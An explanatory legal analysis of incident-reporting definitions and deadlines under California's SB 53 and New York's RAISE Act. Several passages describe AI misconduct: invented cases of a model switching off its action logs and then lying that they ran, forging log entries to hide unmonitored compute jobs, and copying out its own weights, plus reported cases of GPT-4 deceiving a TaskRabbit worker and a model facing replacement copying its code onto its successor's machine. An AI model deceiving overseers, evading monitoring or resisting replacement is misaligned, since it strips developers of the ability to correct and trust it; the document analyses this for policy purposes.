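# Critical Safety Incident Reporting Deadlines in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

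## The two laws, the developers they cover and the terms they share

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, are state laws that require developers of the most advanced AI models to report serious safety failures to the government. Developers have 15 days to report such a failure in California and will have 72 hours in New York once the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws also require developers to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

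Both laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents". Each statute defines four categories of incident, three of which require that harm has already occurred. California's reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES). New York's will go to DIGIT, a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Much of the remaining text is the same in both statutes because New York replaced its first version in 2026 with one that closely follows California's.

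### Why a state would demand reports

The argument for compulsory reports starts from the fact that developers know more about their models than officials do. Officials can read what a developer publishes and try the products it sells, but the developer runs the tests, keeps the logs and often uses its newest model for some time before outsiders can. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill from the last days of the legislative session, cites the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, an expert panel that Governor Gavin Newsom convened in 2024. The panel drew a parallel with the tobacco industry, which concealed its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer, and judged that AI companies hold "the most holistic information" about their models' capabilities and risks.

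Several large developers were already publishing safety policies voluntarily, but legislators in both states found this record too uneven to rely on. The committee's analysts made the same complaint about model cards, the documents that developers usually release with a new model. The cards vary in detail, which may lead a reader to wrongly conclude that one model is safer than another.

The panel also recommended a reporting system for adverse events, meaning harms and failures that come to light once a model is in use. Reports would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. The recommendation addressed what the International AI Safety Report, a survey by nearly 100 experts, called an "evidence dilemma". Governments may adopt useless rules if they act on thin evidence, but they may be unprepared for a jump in capabilities if they wait. Incident reports are one way to gather evidence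 without first deciding what to forbid. Both laws follow the panel's design to the extent that they also let members of the public file reports.

Both statutes include legislative findings, which explain the law's purpose but do not require anyone to report anything. California's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), state that timely incident reports enable the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" if advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the current text of the RAISE Act, contains nearly the same sentence but mentions only monitoring. Both legislatures hoped to learn of dangerous capabilities as they emerged, but the reporting duty they created begins only after an incident has happened.

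### How the laws came about

SB 53 succeeded a much more demanding bill, SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to hire outside auditors. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee these rules. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he appointed the working group to find an approach with a firmer empirical basis.

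The group published its final report on 17 June 2025. Three weeks later, Senator Scott Wiener turned SB 53, which had covered whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, into a transparency bill based on the group's recommendations. His press release of 9 July 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, already gives the 15-day limit, though the reports were at first to go to the Attorney General.

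Legislators then narrowed the bill to meet industry objections. They dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also replaced public disclosure of developers' risk assessments of internally used models with confidential summaries to OES. Anthropic, a frontier model developer, supported the bill, while two industry associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). The incident-reporting duty began when the law took effect on 1 January 2026, the date Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* had given before the signing.

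New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, in a form closer to SB 1047. That version applied to companies that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). It would have barred developers from releasing a model that they judged to create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* reports that the 72-hour limit was in the bill from the beginning.

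Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version on 19 December 2025, but only after the legislature had agreed to amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill placed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendment into law on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment repealed the original article and replaced it with one that uses California's definitions and omits the ban on release. It also moved the effective date to 1 January 2027.

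The rewritten RAISE Act kept the 72-hour reporting deadline. When Hochul signed the first version, its sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, listed the shorter deadline among the protections that went beyond California's (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025).

### Which developers the laws cover

Coverage depends first on the type of model. Both laws define a "foundation model" as an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, produces general output and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. A **frontier model** is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training in which the model receives rewards for good results), so a model can exceed the threshold after its initial training. The European Union's AI Act uses a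 default threshold ten times lower, 10^25, to identify models that pose systemic risk.

Computing power is an indirect measure of danger. It is easy to state in a statute, and a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it does not measure what a model can do. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that the computing power needed for a catastrophically harmful model may fall as training becomes more efficient. SB 53 therefore requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting no later than 2027, whether the legislature should change the definitions. California also encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving foundation models below the threshold. New York's text has no clause encouraging such reports.

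A **frontier developer** is a person who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. In the statutes, "person" includes companies, partnerships and other private bodies. A company that starts a training run intended to exceed 10^26 operations is a frontier developer from the first day of the run, even if it is far from having a product.

The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research. SB 53 does not expressly include either limit, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* concludes that the law may bind developers outside California.

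A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. OpenAI is far above that threshold. MultiState lists it with Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta among the companies the original New York bill targeted. Examples of the lower tier are harder to find because few companies with modest sales could afford a training run of this size. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024 to do research before selling any product, would be one if it began such a run without having $500 million in revenue. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a small frontier laboratory controlled by a technology giant is a large frontier developer whatever its own sales. A frontier developer whose annual revenue passes $500 million moves to the upper tier at the start of the next calendar year.

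Both laws require frontier developers of every size to report critical safety incidents. Each statute places the duty on "a frontier developer", although law-firm summaries of the RAISE Act concentrate on the largest companies, and one passage in Davis Polk's summary describes the 72-hour duty as one for large developers. New York's civil penalties for a missed report do apply only to large developers, a category that depends on revenue. All frontier developers must also publish a basic transparency report when they release a new model, stating its intended uses and any restrictions on them, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is, in brief, the risk that a frontier model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

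Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how they identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect unreleased models from theft and respond to incidents. They must review it at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with their reasons. Their transparency reports must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. They must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their framework, and they must send the state periodic confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. California also requires them to provide an internal channel through which employees can raise safety concerns anonymously. New York also requires them to file a disclosure statement about their ownership and contacts, renew it at least every two years and pay a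 share of the cost of running DIGIT.

**Internal use** is a developer's use of a model within its own organisation, often before the public has access. Neither statute defines the phrase, but both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A company can therefore give a model to outside testers, or have its own engineers work with it for months, without deploying it. The transparency report is due only at deployment, although the committee's analysts warned that the most serious risks may emerge well before release. The duty to report incidents covers every frontier model a developer has, deployed or not, and the developer must state in the report whether the incident was associated with internal use.

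### The federal dispute over state AI laws

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no law that overrides SB 53 or the RAISE Act. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But the suits mentioned in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) concerned Colorado's AI Act, which the state rewrote before any court ruled. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in several areas, including incident reporting, but its co-sponsor Lori Trahan proposed on 19 November to let more protective state laws stand.

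The full text of that revision is not yet public, and Democrats, who won both chambers in November, take control in January. What they will do about AI is still unclear, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The length of any override is also in dispute. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes a Republican state legislator from Utah who opposes a three-year bar on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Under Trahan's proposal, if Congress chose a reporting deadline between 72 hours and 15 days, New York's limit could survive as the more protective rule while California's was overridden.

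## What counts as a critical safety incident

Neither law requires an incident report until an event meets the definition of a **critical safety incident**. The California Legislature listed four categories in SB 53. New York's legislators copied them almost word for word when they rewrote their own law, in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The categories are:

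1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised modification or copying-out of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm resulting from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

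A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Anyone who has a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The statutes do not specify who must have tampered with the weights, so it could be a foreign intelligence service, an employee or the model itself.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone or anything has been harmed. Weight theft and loss of control count only if they injure someone, though a single minor injury is enough. Property damage alone does not qualify. If a model escaped its developer's control and drained $900 million from bank accounts without injuring anyone, the event would not count as a loss-of-control incident. Neither law defines "loss of control", so it is unclear how much control a developer must lose before the phrase applies.

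### Catastrophic risk

Two of the four categories depend on the term **catastrophic risk**. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model, through the way its developer builds, stores, uses or deploys it, will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property damage or losses of more than $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

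- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Under the definition, whether a risk counts when a human is in charge depends on the type of danger. The risk counts if a model gives expert help with a nerve agent to a terrorist. It probably does not count if a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, because the gang is supervising the model.

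Both laws also exclude some risks. A risk does not count if it comes from information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This fits the California working group's advice to focus on "marginal risk", the danger that models add beyond that of older tools such as search engines. The laws also exclude lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. "Property" includes intangible property, but a fall in share prices does not count as a loss, so a model that set off a stock market crash would not meet the $1 billion test on that basis alone.

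Some harm must already have occurred for a catastrophic risk to have "materialised", but how much is less clear. On the stricter and more natural reading, the harm must itself be large-scale, with more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in losses. On a looser reading, three deaths from a pathogen that a model helped to create would be enough if the release could have killed thousands, because the category refers to "harm" without giving a number. SB 53 directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, which gives the looser reading some support in California.

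The imminent-risk rule has the same limitation, because it applies only when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. A July 2025 analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection illustrated the proposed rule with a developer that discovers its model has helped develop a bioweapon. Under the enacted wording, that discovery is not a critical safety incident if the weapon has not been used, unless the model also deceived the developer in the way the deception category describes. Neither statute would therefore require the developer to alert the police within 24 hours, although other laws might.

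### When deception by a model counts

The deception category reflects a warning from the California working group, which wrote that sufficiently capable systems may develop deceptive behaviours to achieve their objectives and may circumvent their safety mechanisms. The group concluded that oversight has to cover internal testing as well as the outputs customers see. A developer must report deceptive behaviour even if it causes no harm, but only if the event meets every part of the definition.

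The model must use deceptive techniques, a phrase that neither statute defines. A forged log entry or a false status report would be deceptive. Openly refusing an instruction is not deceptive, and neither is switching off a log and recording that it was switched off.

The deception must also target the developer. The committee's analysts described a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites use to block bots. When the worker asked whether it was a bot, the model claimed to be a person with impaired vision. Because the model deceived the worker rather than OpenAI, the same conduct would fall outside this category even in ordinary use.

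Deceiving the developer counts only if it serves to subvert the developer's own controls or monitoring. A model that falsely claims to have fixed a software bug has misled its developer but left the controls intact. If a bank uses a model and the model evades the bank's security system, it has subverted the bank's controls, not the developer's. The wording "to subvert" may also require evidence of what the model was trying to do. Intent could be hard to establish if a model disabled a monitor that was slowing down its task and then gave a false account of what happened.

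The exception for evaluations covers only those "designed to elicit this behavior", such as tests of whether a model will deceive researchers. It does not clearly cover unexpected deception during a test of something else, such as hacking skill. OpenAI's agents were being tested on hacking skill when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

Finally, the episode must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. The statutes do not specify what the risk should be compared with or how large an increase is material. The definition of catastrophic risk includes evading a developer's control, so a model that subverts its monitoring may already meet part of it. But the developer must also consider whether the episode points to a greater risk of mass casualties or of losses above $1 billion. If a model fakes a log entry to skip a tedious check, the episode may not meet that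 test, but it might if the model can also break into power companies' networks. The developer makes this judgement first, using evidence that officials usually do not have.

### Four invented cases

If hackers copy the weights of a developer's most advanced model and nobody is hurt, the developer does not have to report the theft to either state as a critical safety incident. That duty arises if the thieves later use the model to injure someone, because the theft will then have resulted in bodily injury. The duty is less clear if the model copied out its own weights, because it would have evaded its developer's control and the weights are intangible property that might be worth more than $1 billion. The developer could argue that it still has the original weights and has lost at most some of its market value, which does not count.

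In the second case, an engineer asks a model to speed up a set of software tests during ordinary internal work. The model switches off the program that records its actions, then tells the engineer that the program ran throughout. It has deceived its developer and subverted its monitoring outside an evaluation. The developer must report the event if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, even though the model has never been released. If the model had disabled the program openly, the developer would not have to report it, however dangerous the model was.

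If the model does the same thing in a test that researchers built to tempt it into disabling its monitoring, the exception for evaluations applies and the developer has no duty to report the result. But the committee's analysts thought that such results raised "substantial concerns" even though they came from research settings. They cited a similar experiment, in which a model due for replacement inserted its own code into the computer meant for the new version.

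In the last case, an unreleased model suddenly becomes able to complete research that would take a skilled team months. It follows its instructions and conceals nothing. This is not a critical safety incident, because each of the four categories requires harm or deception. That remains true even if the new ability greatly increases catastrophic risk, for instance because the model can now also help design weapons. A large frontier developer might still have to describe the model in its internal-use risk summary.

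### How California narrowed the definition

The draft of SB 53 dated 8 July 2025 would have required developers to report more incidents than the enacted law does. They would have had to report unauthorised access to model weights even if nobody came to harm, and loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property" even if nobody was injured. They would also have had to report a model's deception of its developer, even without a showing that it increased catastrophic risk.

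The same draft defined catastrophic risk more broadly in some respects. It covered cyberattacks that a model merely assisted, so the gang's attack on the power grid would have counted. It also covered harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident, so a year of small automated thefts could have added up to $1 billion. But its casualty threshold was higher, at more than 100 people.

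On 16 July, the committee published amendments that Wiener had accepted, including a fifth category of critical safety incident. It would have required a developer to report the first time a model reached a dangerous-capability or catastrophic-risk threshold in the developer's own safety protocol. This was the only trigger in any of these drafts that required neither harm nor a failure of safety. It could have covered the model that suddenly did months of research, if its developer had set a relevant threshold. The draft defined "dangerous capability" as the capacity to help with weapons, take part in cyberattacks, commit certain crimes or evade control. Research ability was not on the list, so a developer might have argued that its protocol had no threshold for research.

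The committee's analysts cited developers' own disclosures to justify the addition. Google had disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI had reported in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The analysts argued that such thresholds show how a developer judges risk, and that outside experts can check a developer's results by testing its models against the same thresholds.

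According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the Assembly amended the bill on 17 July, 2 September and 5 September. By 5 September, the amendments had removed the fifth category, and the other four had their present wording. In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said one concession to the bill's opponents limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". Its list of the main changes did not mention the removal of the fifth category.

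The revised bill returned to the committee on 11 September, two days before the Assembly's final vote. The chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told members that the Assembly had substantially amended it since July, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

SB 53's whistleblower section uses a broader definition, which may be left over from an earlier draft. It counts theft of model weights that results in property damage, as well as death or bodily injury, and it applies to all foundation models. The definition helps determine which employees are protected, because the law covers those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An employee who works to prevent thefts that could damage property may therefore be protected, even though the employer would not have to report such a theft to OES.

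### What New York gave up

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), required reports of "safety incidents". A safety incident was either a known case of critical harm or one of the following events, if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm":

- a frontier model autonomously engaging in behaviour that no user had requested;
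- theft, malicious use, accidental release, unauthorised access to or escape of model weights;
- the critical failure of any technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of a frontier model.

Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused or materially enabled by a large developer's model. The harm had to come about through a weapon of mass destruction or through serious crimes that the model committed without meaningful human intervention. An earlier print of the bill, S6953-A, included only warning signs among the reportable incidents, not critical harm itself, according to the New York State Legislature's text.

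New York dropped most of those warning signs when it adopted California's definition. The June bill would have required developers to report stolen weights even if no one had been injured, provided the theft gave clear evidence of increased risk. It also covered serious failures of a developer's controls on the same condition, including failures due to human error. Deception by a model is now the only reportable event that doesn't require harm.

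The new definition covers some events that the old one did not. The casualty threshold fell from 100 to more than 50, and evading control became one way a model can create a catastrophic risk. The reporting duty now also applies to frontier developers that fell below the June bill's spending threshold.

The table applies each version to the invented cases, assuming in the last column that the present New York law is in force.

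| Case | SB 53 draft, 8 July 2025 | SB 53 with the 16 July amendments | RAISE bill passed in June 2025 | Both laws now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers steal weights and nobody is hurt | Report | Report | Report if the theft gives demonstrable evidence of increased risk | No report |
| A model deceptively disables monitoring during internal work | Report | Report | Report if the event gives demonstrable evidence of increased risk | Report if the event demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
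| A model does so in a test built to provoke it | No report | Report only if the model reaches a threshold for the first time | Possibly, as the bill has no exception for tests | No report |
| A model suddenly does months of research without misbehaving | No report | Report if the model reaches a relevant threshold for the first time | No report | No report |

The June bill would not have required a report on the research model either. It covered near misses and other signs of danger, but only if they arose from an incident. New York therefore gave up early warnings of safety failures, but it had never required developers to report a capability gain without an incident.

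### Arguments for broad and narrow wording

The main argument for a broad definition is that reports should help prevent disasters. The committee's analysts wrote in July 2025 that California's system was meant to identify and reduce potential harms before they became catastrophes. A report that is due only after people have died cannot do that for the incident it describes, though it may help officials prevent the next one. In New York, the State Senate published Senator Andrew Gounardes's argument for the original bill, which was that safety standards and incident reporting would keep the state "ahead of emerging threats".

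The California working group also saw a benefit in collecting many reports. It noted that government monitoring in other fields covers near misses, equipment malfunctions and medical complications. Officials and companies can combine such reports to find common causes, coordinate their responses and judge whether a regulation is worth its cost. Fatal incidents are likely to be much rarer than near misses, so a system that mostly covers harmful incidents may give officials too few cases to learn from.

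Supporters of narrower laws worried about uncertainty and cost. Hochul complained that the original RAISE Act lacked "adequate specificity", referring to its obligations in general and not only to incident reports. TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters* reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark also objected to the bill's breadth and thought it could put smaller companies at risk. In California, Wiener had described even the broader July list as "carefully defined". Industry groups still wanted changes, and the San Francisco Public Press reports that bargaining with them in the final weeks also weakened the bill's protections for whistleblowers.

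Requiring harm makes the duty easier to apply, because a developer can usually establish that someone has been injured more easily than that a risk has increased. California's draft of 8 July could have produced many trivial reports, since a contractor who opened a file of model weights with an expired permission would have had unauthorised access to it. Some of New York's wording was also loose, since an AI agent that chooses its own intermediate steps may often do things that no user has specifically requested.

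This objection is weaker against the June RAISE bill as a whole, because an event also had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That condition would have excluded the contractor with the expired permission and most of an agent's routine choices. Developers would have had to make difficult judgements about risk, but the present laws require a similar judgement whenever a model deceives its developer. The legislatures could have applied the same test to stolen weights and failed controls.

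## How long developers have to report, and when the time starts

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, counted from when the developer discovers it. New York gives them 72 hours, counted from a determination that an incident has occurred or from when the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that one has. Neither law counts from the incident itself, so a developer that takes two months to notice a failure still has the full period once it does.

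### The wording of the deadlines

Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, as reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, requires a frontier developer to report any critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. The law does not define discovery.

New York's rule is in Article 44-B of the General Business Law. Under the text in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a frontier developer must report to DIGIT within 72 hours of either:

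- "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred"; or
- the developer "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred.

A determination means that someone has weighed the evidence and decided that the event meets the definition. The text does not specify who decides, but presumably the developer does. Reasonable belief requires less, because it depends on what the known facts would lead a sensible person to believe. A developer therefore cannot delay the deadline by declining to draw an obvious conclusion. But it must actually have learned the facts, and neither state's reporting section covers incidents that a developer should have discovered but did not.

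Many summaries of the New York law count the 72 hours only from the determination that an incident occurred. Governor Hochul's office did so from the start. Her December 2025 memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), described a duty to report within 72 hours of "having made or reached the determination". Her press release, carried in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, gave the limit as 72 hours from "determining that an incident occurred", as did Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*.

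According to a summary in the National Law Review, the bill Hochul signed that month gave developers 72 hours from "learning of the incident", or from reasonably believing one had occurred, to report it to the state's homeland security and emergency services division. The March 2026 amendment replaced "learning of the incident" with a determination that one had occurred, kept reasonable belief, and changed the recipient to DIGIT.

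A developer that relied on the governor's wording might not start counting the hours until its lawyers finished their analysis. The Department of Financial Services gives both starting points on its website, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

### The 24-hour rule

The imminent-risk rule has the same wording in both states. The developer must disclose the incident within 24 hours to an authority "that is appropriate based on the nature of that incident". Summaries often misstate this rule in one of two ways.

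California's statute lets the developer choose which authority receives the 24-hour notice, giving law enforcement and public safety agencies as examples, but it names OES as the recipient of the 15-day report. Suppose a model has escaped its developer's control, injured a patient by changing the settings on a San Diego hospital's equipment, and can still reach that equipment. The developer could notify the San Diego police, who could get to the hospital within minutes. OES might be an appropriate choice in other cases, such as an emergency that affects several counties.

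The other mistake is to say that New York has only a 72-hour rule. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), for example, compares New York's 72 hours with California's 15 days and mentions neither state's 24-hour rule. A reader could wrongly conclude that a developer in New York has 72 hours, rather than 24, to warn anyone of a danger to life.

The urgent notice does not replace the ordinary report. Infobae reports that a New York developer must still file with the state within 72 hours after warning the police. California's section has the same structure and can be read the same way, so a developer that calls the police on the day it discovers an incident would still owe OES a report within 15 days.

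The 24 hours start when the developer discovers the danger, which may be well after it discovers the incident. This rule does not include New York's reasonable-belief standard, so a developer that feared for someone's life might argue that it had not discovered the danger until it confirmed its fears. That argument is weak, because the developer only has to discover a risk, and good reason to fear for someone's life is normally evidence of a risk.

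### Noticing, understanding and concluding

A developer usually learns about an incident in stages. Someone notices something odd, investigators work out what happened, and the company decides whether the event fits the legal definition. Days or weeks can pass between these stages, so the deadline depends heavily on which one starts the reporting period.

Mondaq's *What CIRCIA Means For The Nation's Critical Infrastructure* discusses a federal rule on cyber incidents that also relies on reasonable belief. It describes reasonable belief as a lower standard than a confirmed conclusion, but it still requires enough investigation to give the belief a factual basis. In the article's example, an operator at a water utility sees a control system communicating with the outside world when it should not. The cause could be a misconfigured device, a curious researcher or the start of an attack. On that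 account, the operator's observation alone would not start the 72 hours, but the utility could not wait for a full forensic report either.

Incidents involving AI models may take longer to understand than ordinary hacking. If a model has deceived its developer, some of the records investigators rely on may be false because the model wrote them. The developer may also have to run new tests of the model's abilities to find out whether the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. For the categories that require an injury, the developer may have to rely on customers or strangers to learn that one occurred.

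Neither law specifies whether a developer has discovered an incident when a junior engineer sees it, when an automated monitor issues an alert that nobody reads, or only when someone with authority to report it learns of it. A compliance guide in the National Law Review (2026) advises developers to record when the relevant facts became known, who assessed the event and when they made decisions about reporting. These records would probably be the main evidence in a dispute about when the time started, and the developer would hold them. The guide also warns developers not to assume that they can always wait for final confirmation, and suggests rehearsing with a simulated incident to see whether staff recognise a possible trigger and reach the right people promptly.

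### An invented incident under both laws

Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model to manage the computers it uses to train other models. On day 0, the model starts its own jobs, which the monitoring software does not cover, and writes false log entries to hide them. On day 4, an engineer notices that the computers are using more electricity than the logs can explain and suspects a faulty meter. On day 10, the security team recovers the original records and traces the discrepancy to the model. On day 20, the company's lawyers conclude that the episode demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, which makes it a critical safety incident. The model has not injured anyone or put anyone in immediate danger.

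The due date depends on which of these days starts the time:

| Starting point | California report due | New York report due |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer sees the anomaly (day 4) | Day 19 | Day 7, but only if the anomaly already supports a reasonable belief |
| The security team traces the cause (day 10) | Day 25 | Day 13 |
| The lawyers conclude that the incident qualifies (day 20) | Day 35 | Day 23 |

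In California, the earliest defensible due date is day 19 and the latest is day 35. The argument for day 19 is that people can discover an event before they understand it, as when someone discovers a fire without knowing its cause. That argument is weak here because the engineer saw only an unexplained use of electricity. It would be much stronger if the engineer had found the false log entries on day 4.

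The case for day 35 is that deception becomes a critical safety incident only if it demonstrates a greater catastrophic risk, so the developer could not discover such an incident until it had made that judgement. But this reading would let a developer extend the deadline by prolonging its legal review. The 24-hour rule also uses the verb "discover", so the same reading would let a developer hold back a warning about a danger to life until its lawyers had finished.

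The most natural reading of California's text puts the deadline on day 25. The developer knew by day 10 what the model had done, and the lawyers then applied the definition to facts the company already had. The statute also lets a developer amend its report if it discovers more, so the legislature evidently expected some first reports to be incomplete.

In New York, the earliest defensible start date is day 13. The law requires "facts sufficient" for a reasonable belief, and excess electricity use does not suggest that a model has deceived anyone. The latest start date is day 23, which a developer could defend in two ways.

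A developer might claim to comply as long as it reports within 72 hours of its determination, because section 1422 joins its two starting points with "or" and does not specify which prevails when they fall on different days. The legislature did write "whichever occurs earlier" elsewhere in the Act, in the rule on renewing disclosure statements, which supports the developer's reading. But a developer will nearly always learn the facts that support a reasonable belief before it reaches a determination, so this reading would leave the clause about reasonable belief with almost no effect. Courts usually avoid interpretations that make part of a statute redundant.

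The developer has a better argument if its researchers spent days 10 to 20 testing the model and learned only at the end that it could do serious damage. In that case, it may not have had grounds on day 10 to believe that catastrophic risk had increased. But the report was due on day 13 if the developer already knew the facts on day 10 and its lawyers spent the next ten days discussing them.

Uncertainty about when the time starts therefore matters almost as much as the length of the deadline. New York's limit is 12 days shorter than California's, but California's earliest and latest defensible due dates are 16 days apart. A New York report filed on day 23 would arrive four days after California's earliest defensible due date.

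The 24-hour rule would change the timetable if the investigation uncovered a danger to life. Suppose the security team finds on day 14 that one of the hidden jobs is interfering with hospital ventilators. The developer would have to tell an appropriate authority by day 15 under either state's law, whatever stage its lawyers had reached. The reports to OES and DIGIT would still be due.

A developer covered by both laws will have the same facts for both reports. Once it has prepared the New York report, it has little reason to wait another 12 days to file California's, so it may file both by the shorter deadline.

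### Arguments for speed and for delay

Fisher Phillips describes the 72-hour limit as one of the most contentious points in the negotiations over the RAISE Act. New York's legislators explained the limit only briefly. In the amendment published by the New York State Senate, they found that timely reporting is essential so that public authorities are "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety".

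Federal officials have made a fuller case for fast reporting in cybersecurity, where the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is preparing its own 72-hour rule. According to Federal News Network's *CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules* (2026), CISA wants prompt reports so it can send help to victims, spot trends across industries and warn other potential targets. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, also said that one organization's detection protects others, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026).

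Each of these benefits could apply to AI. If one developer's model finds a way to falsify its logs, other developers may be using similar models and monitoring software. A warning after three days would give them more time to check than a warning after 15. But Section 1422 only lets DIGIT pass reports to other government bodies and sets up no system for warning companies, so an early warning is less certain than under CISA's rule. Practical help is also less certain, because a new office in a financial regulator may not have engineers who can contain a model.

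Early reporting also helps preserve evidence, because officials can request records while they still exist. Companies routinely overwrite logs, and in the invented case the model had an incentive to delete the originals. CISA's proposed rule would require organisations to keep information about a reported incident for two years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026). Neither state's reporting section has such a requirement.

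One argument for giving developers more time is that their reports would be more accurate. Early accounts of an incident may name the wrong cause, and officials who act on them may look for the wrong problem. A developer that had filed a report when its engineer first saw the anomaly, for example, would have told the state about a possible faulty meter. Another argument is that developers also have to contain the incident. The people who know a model well enough to explain its behaviour are often the people who need to cut off its access, and they cannot do both at once.

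If developers report every suspicious event in case it later qualifies, officials may spend their time on trivial cases and miss a serious one. Critics of CISA's proposal have made a similar complaint about its breadth and its unclear definition of a reportable incident. This risk is much smaller under the state AI laws, and DIGIT is more likely to receive too few reports than too many. CISA expects its rule to cover about 316,000 organisations, whereas the state laws cover a small number of developers and define incidents narrowly.

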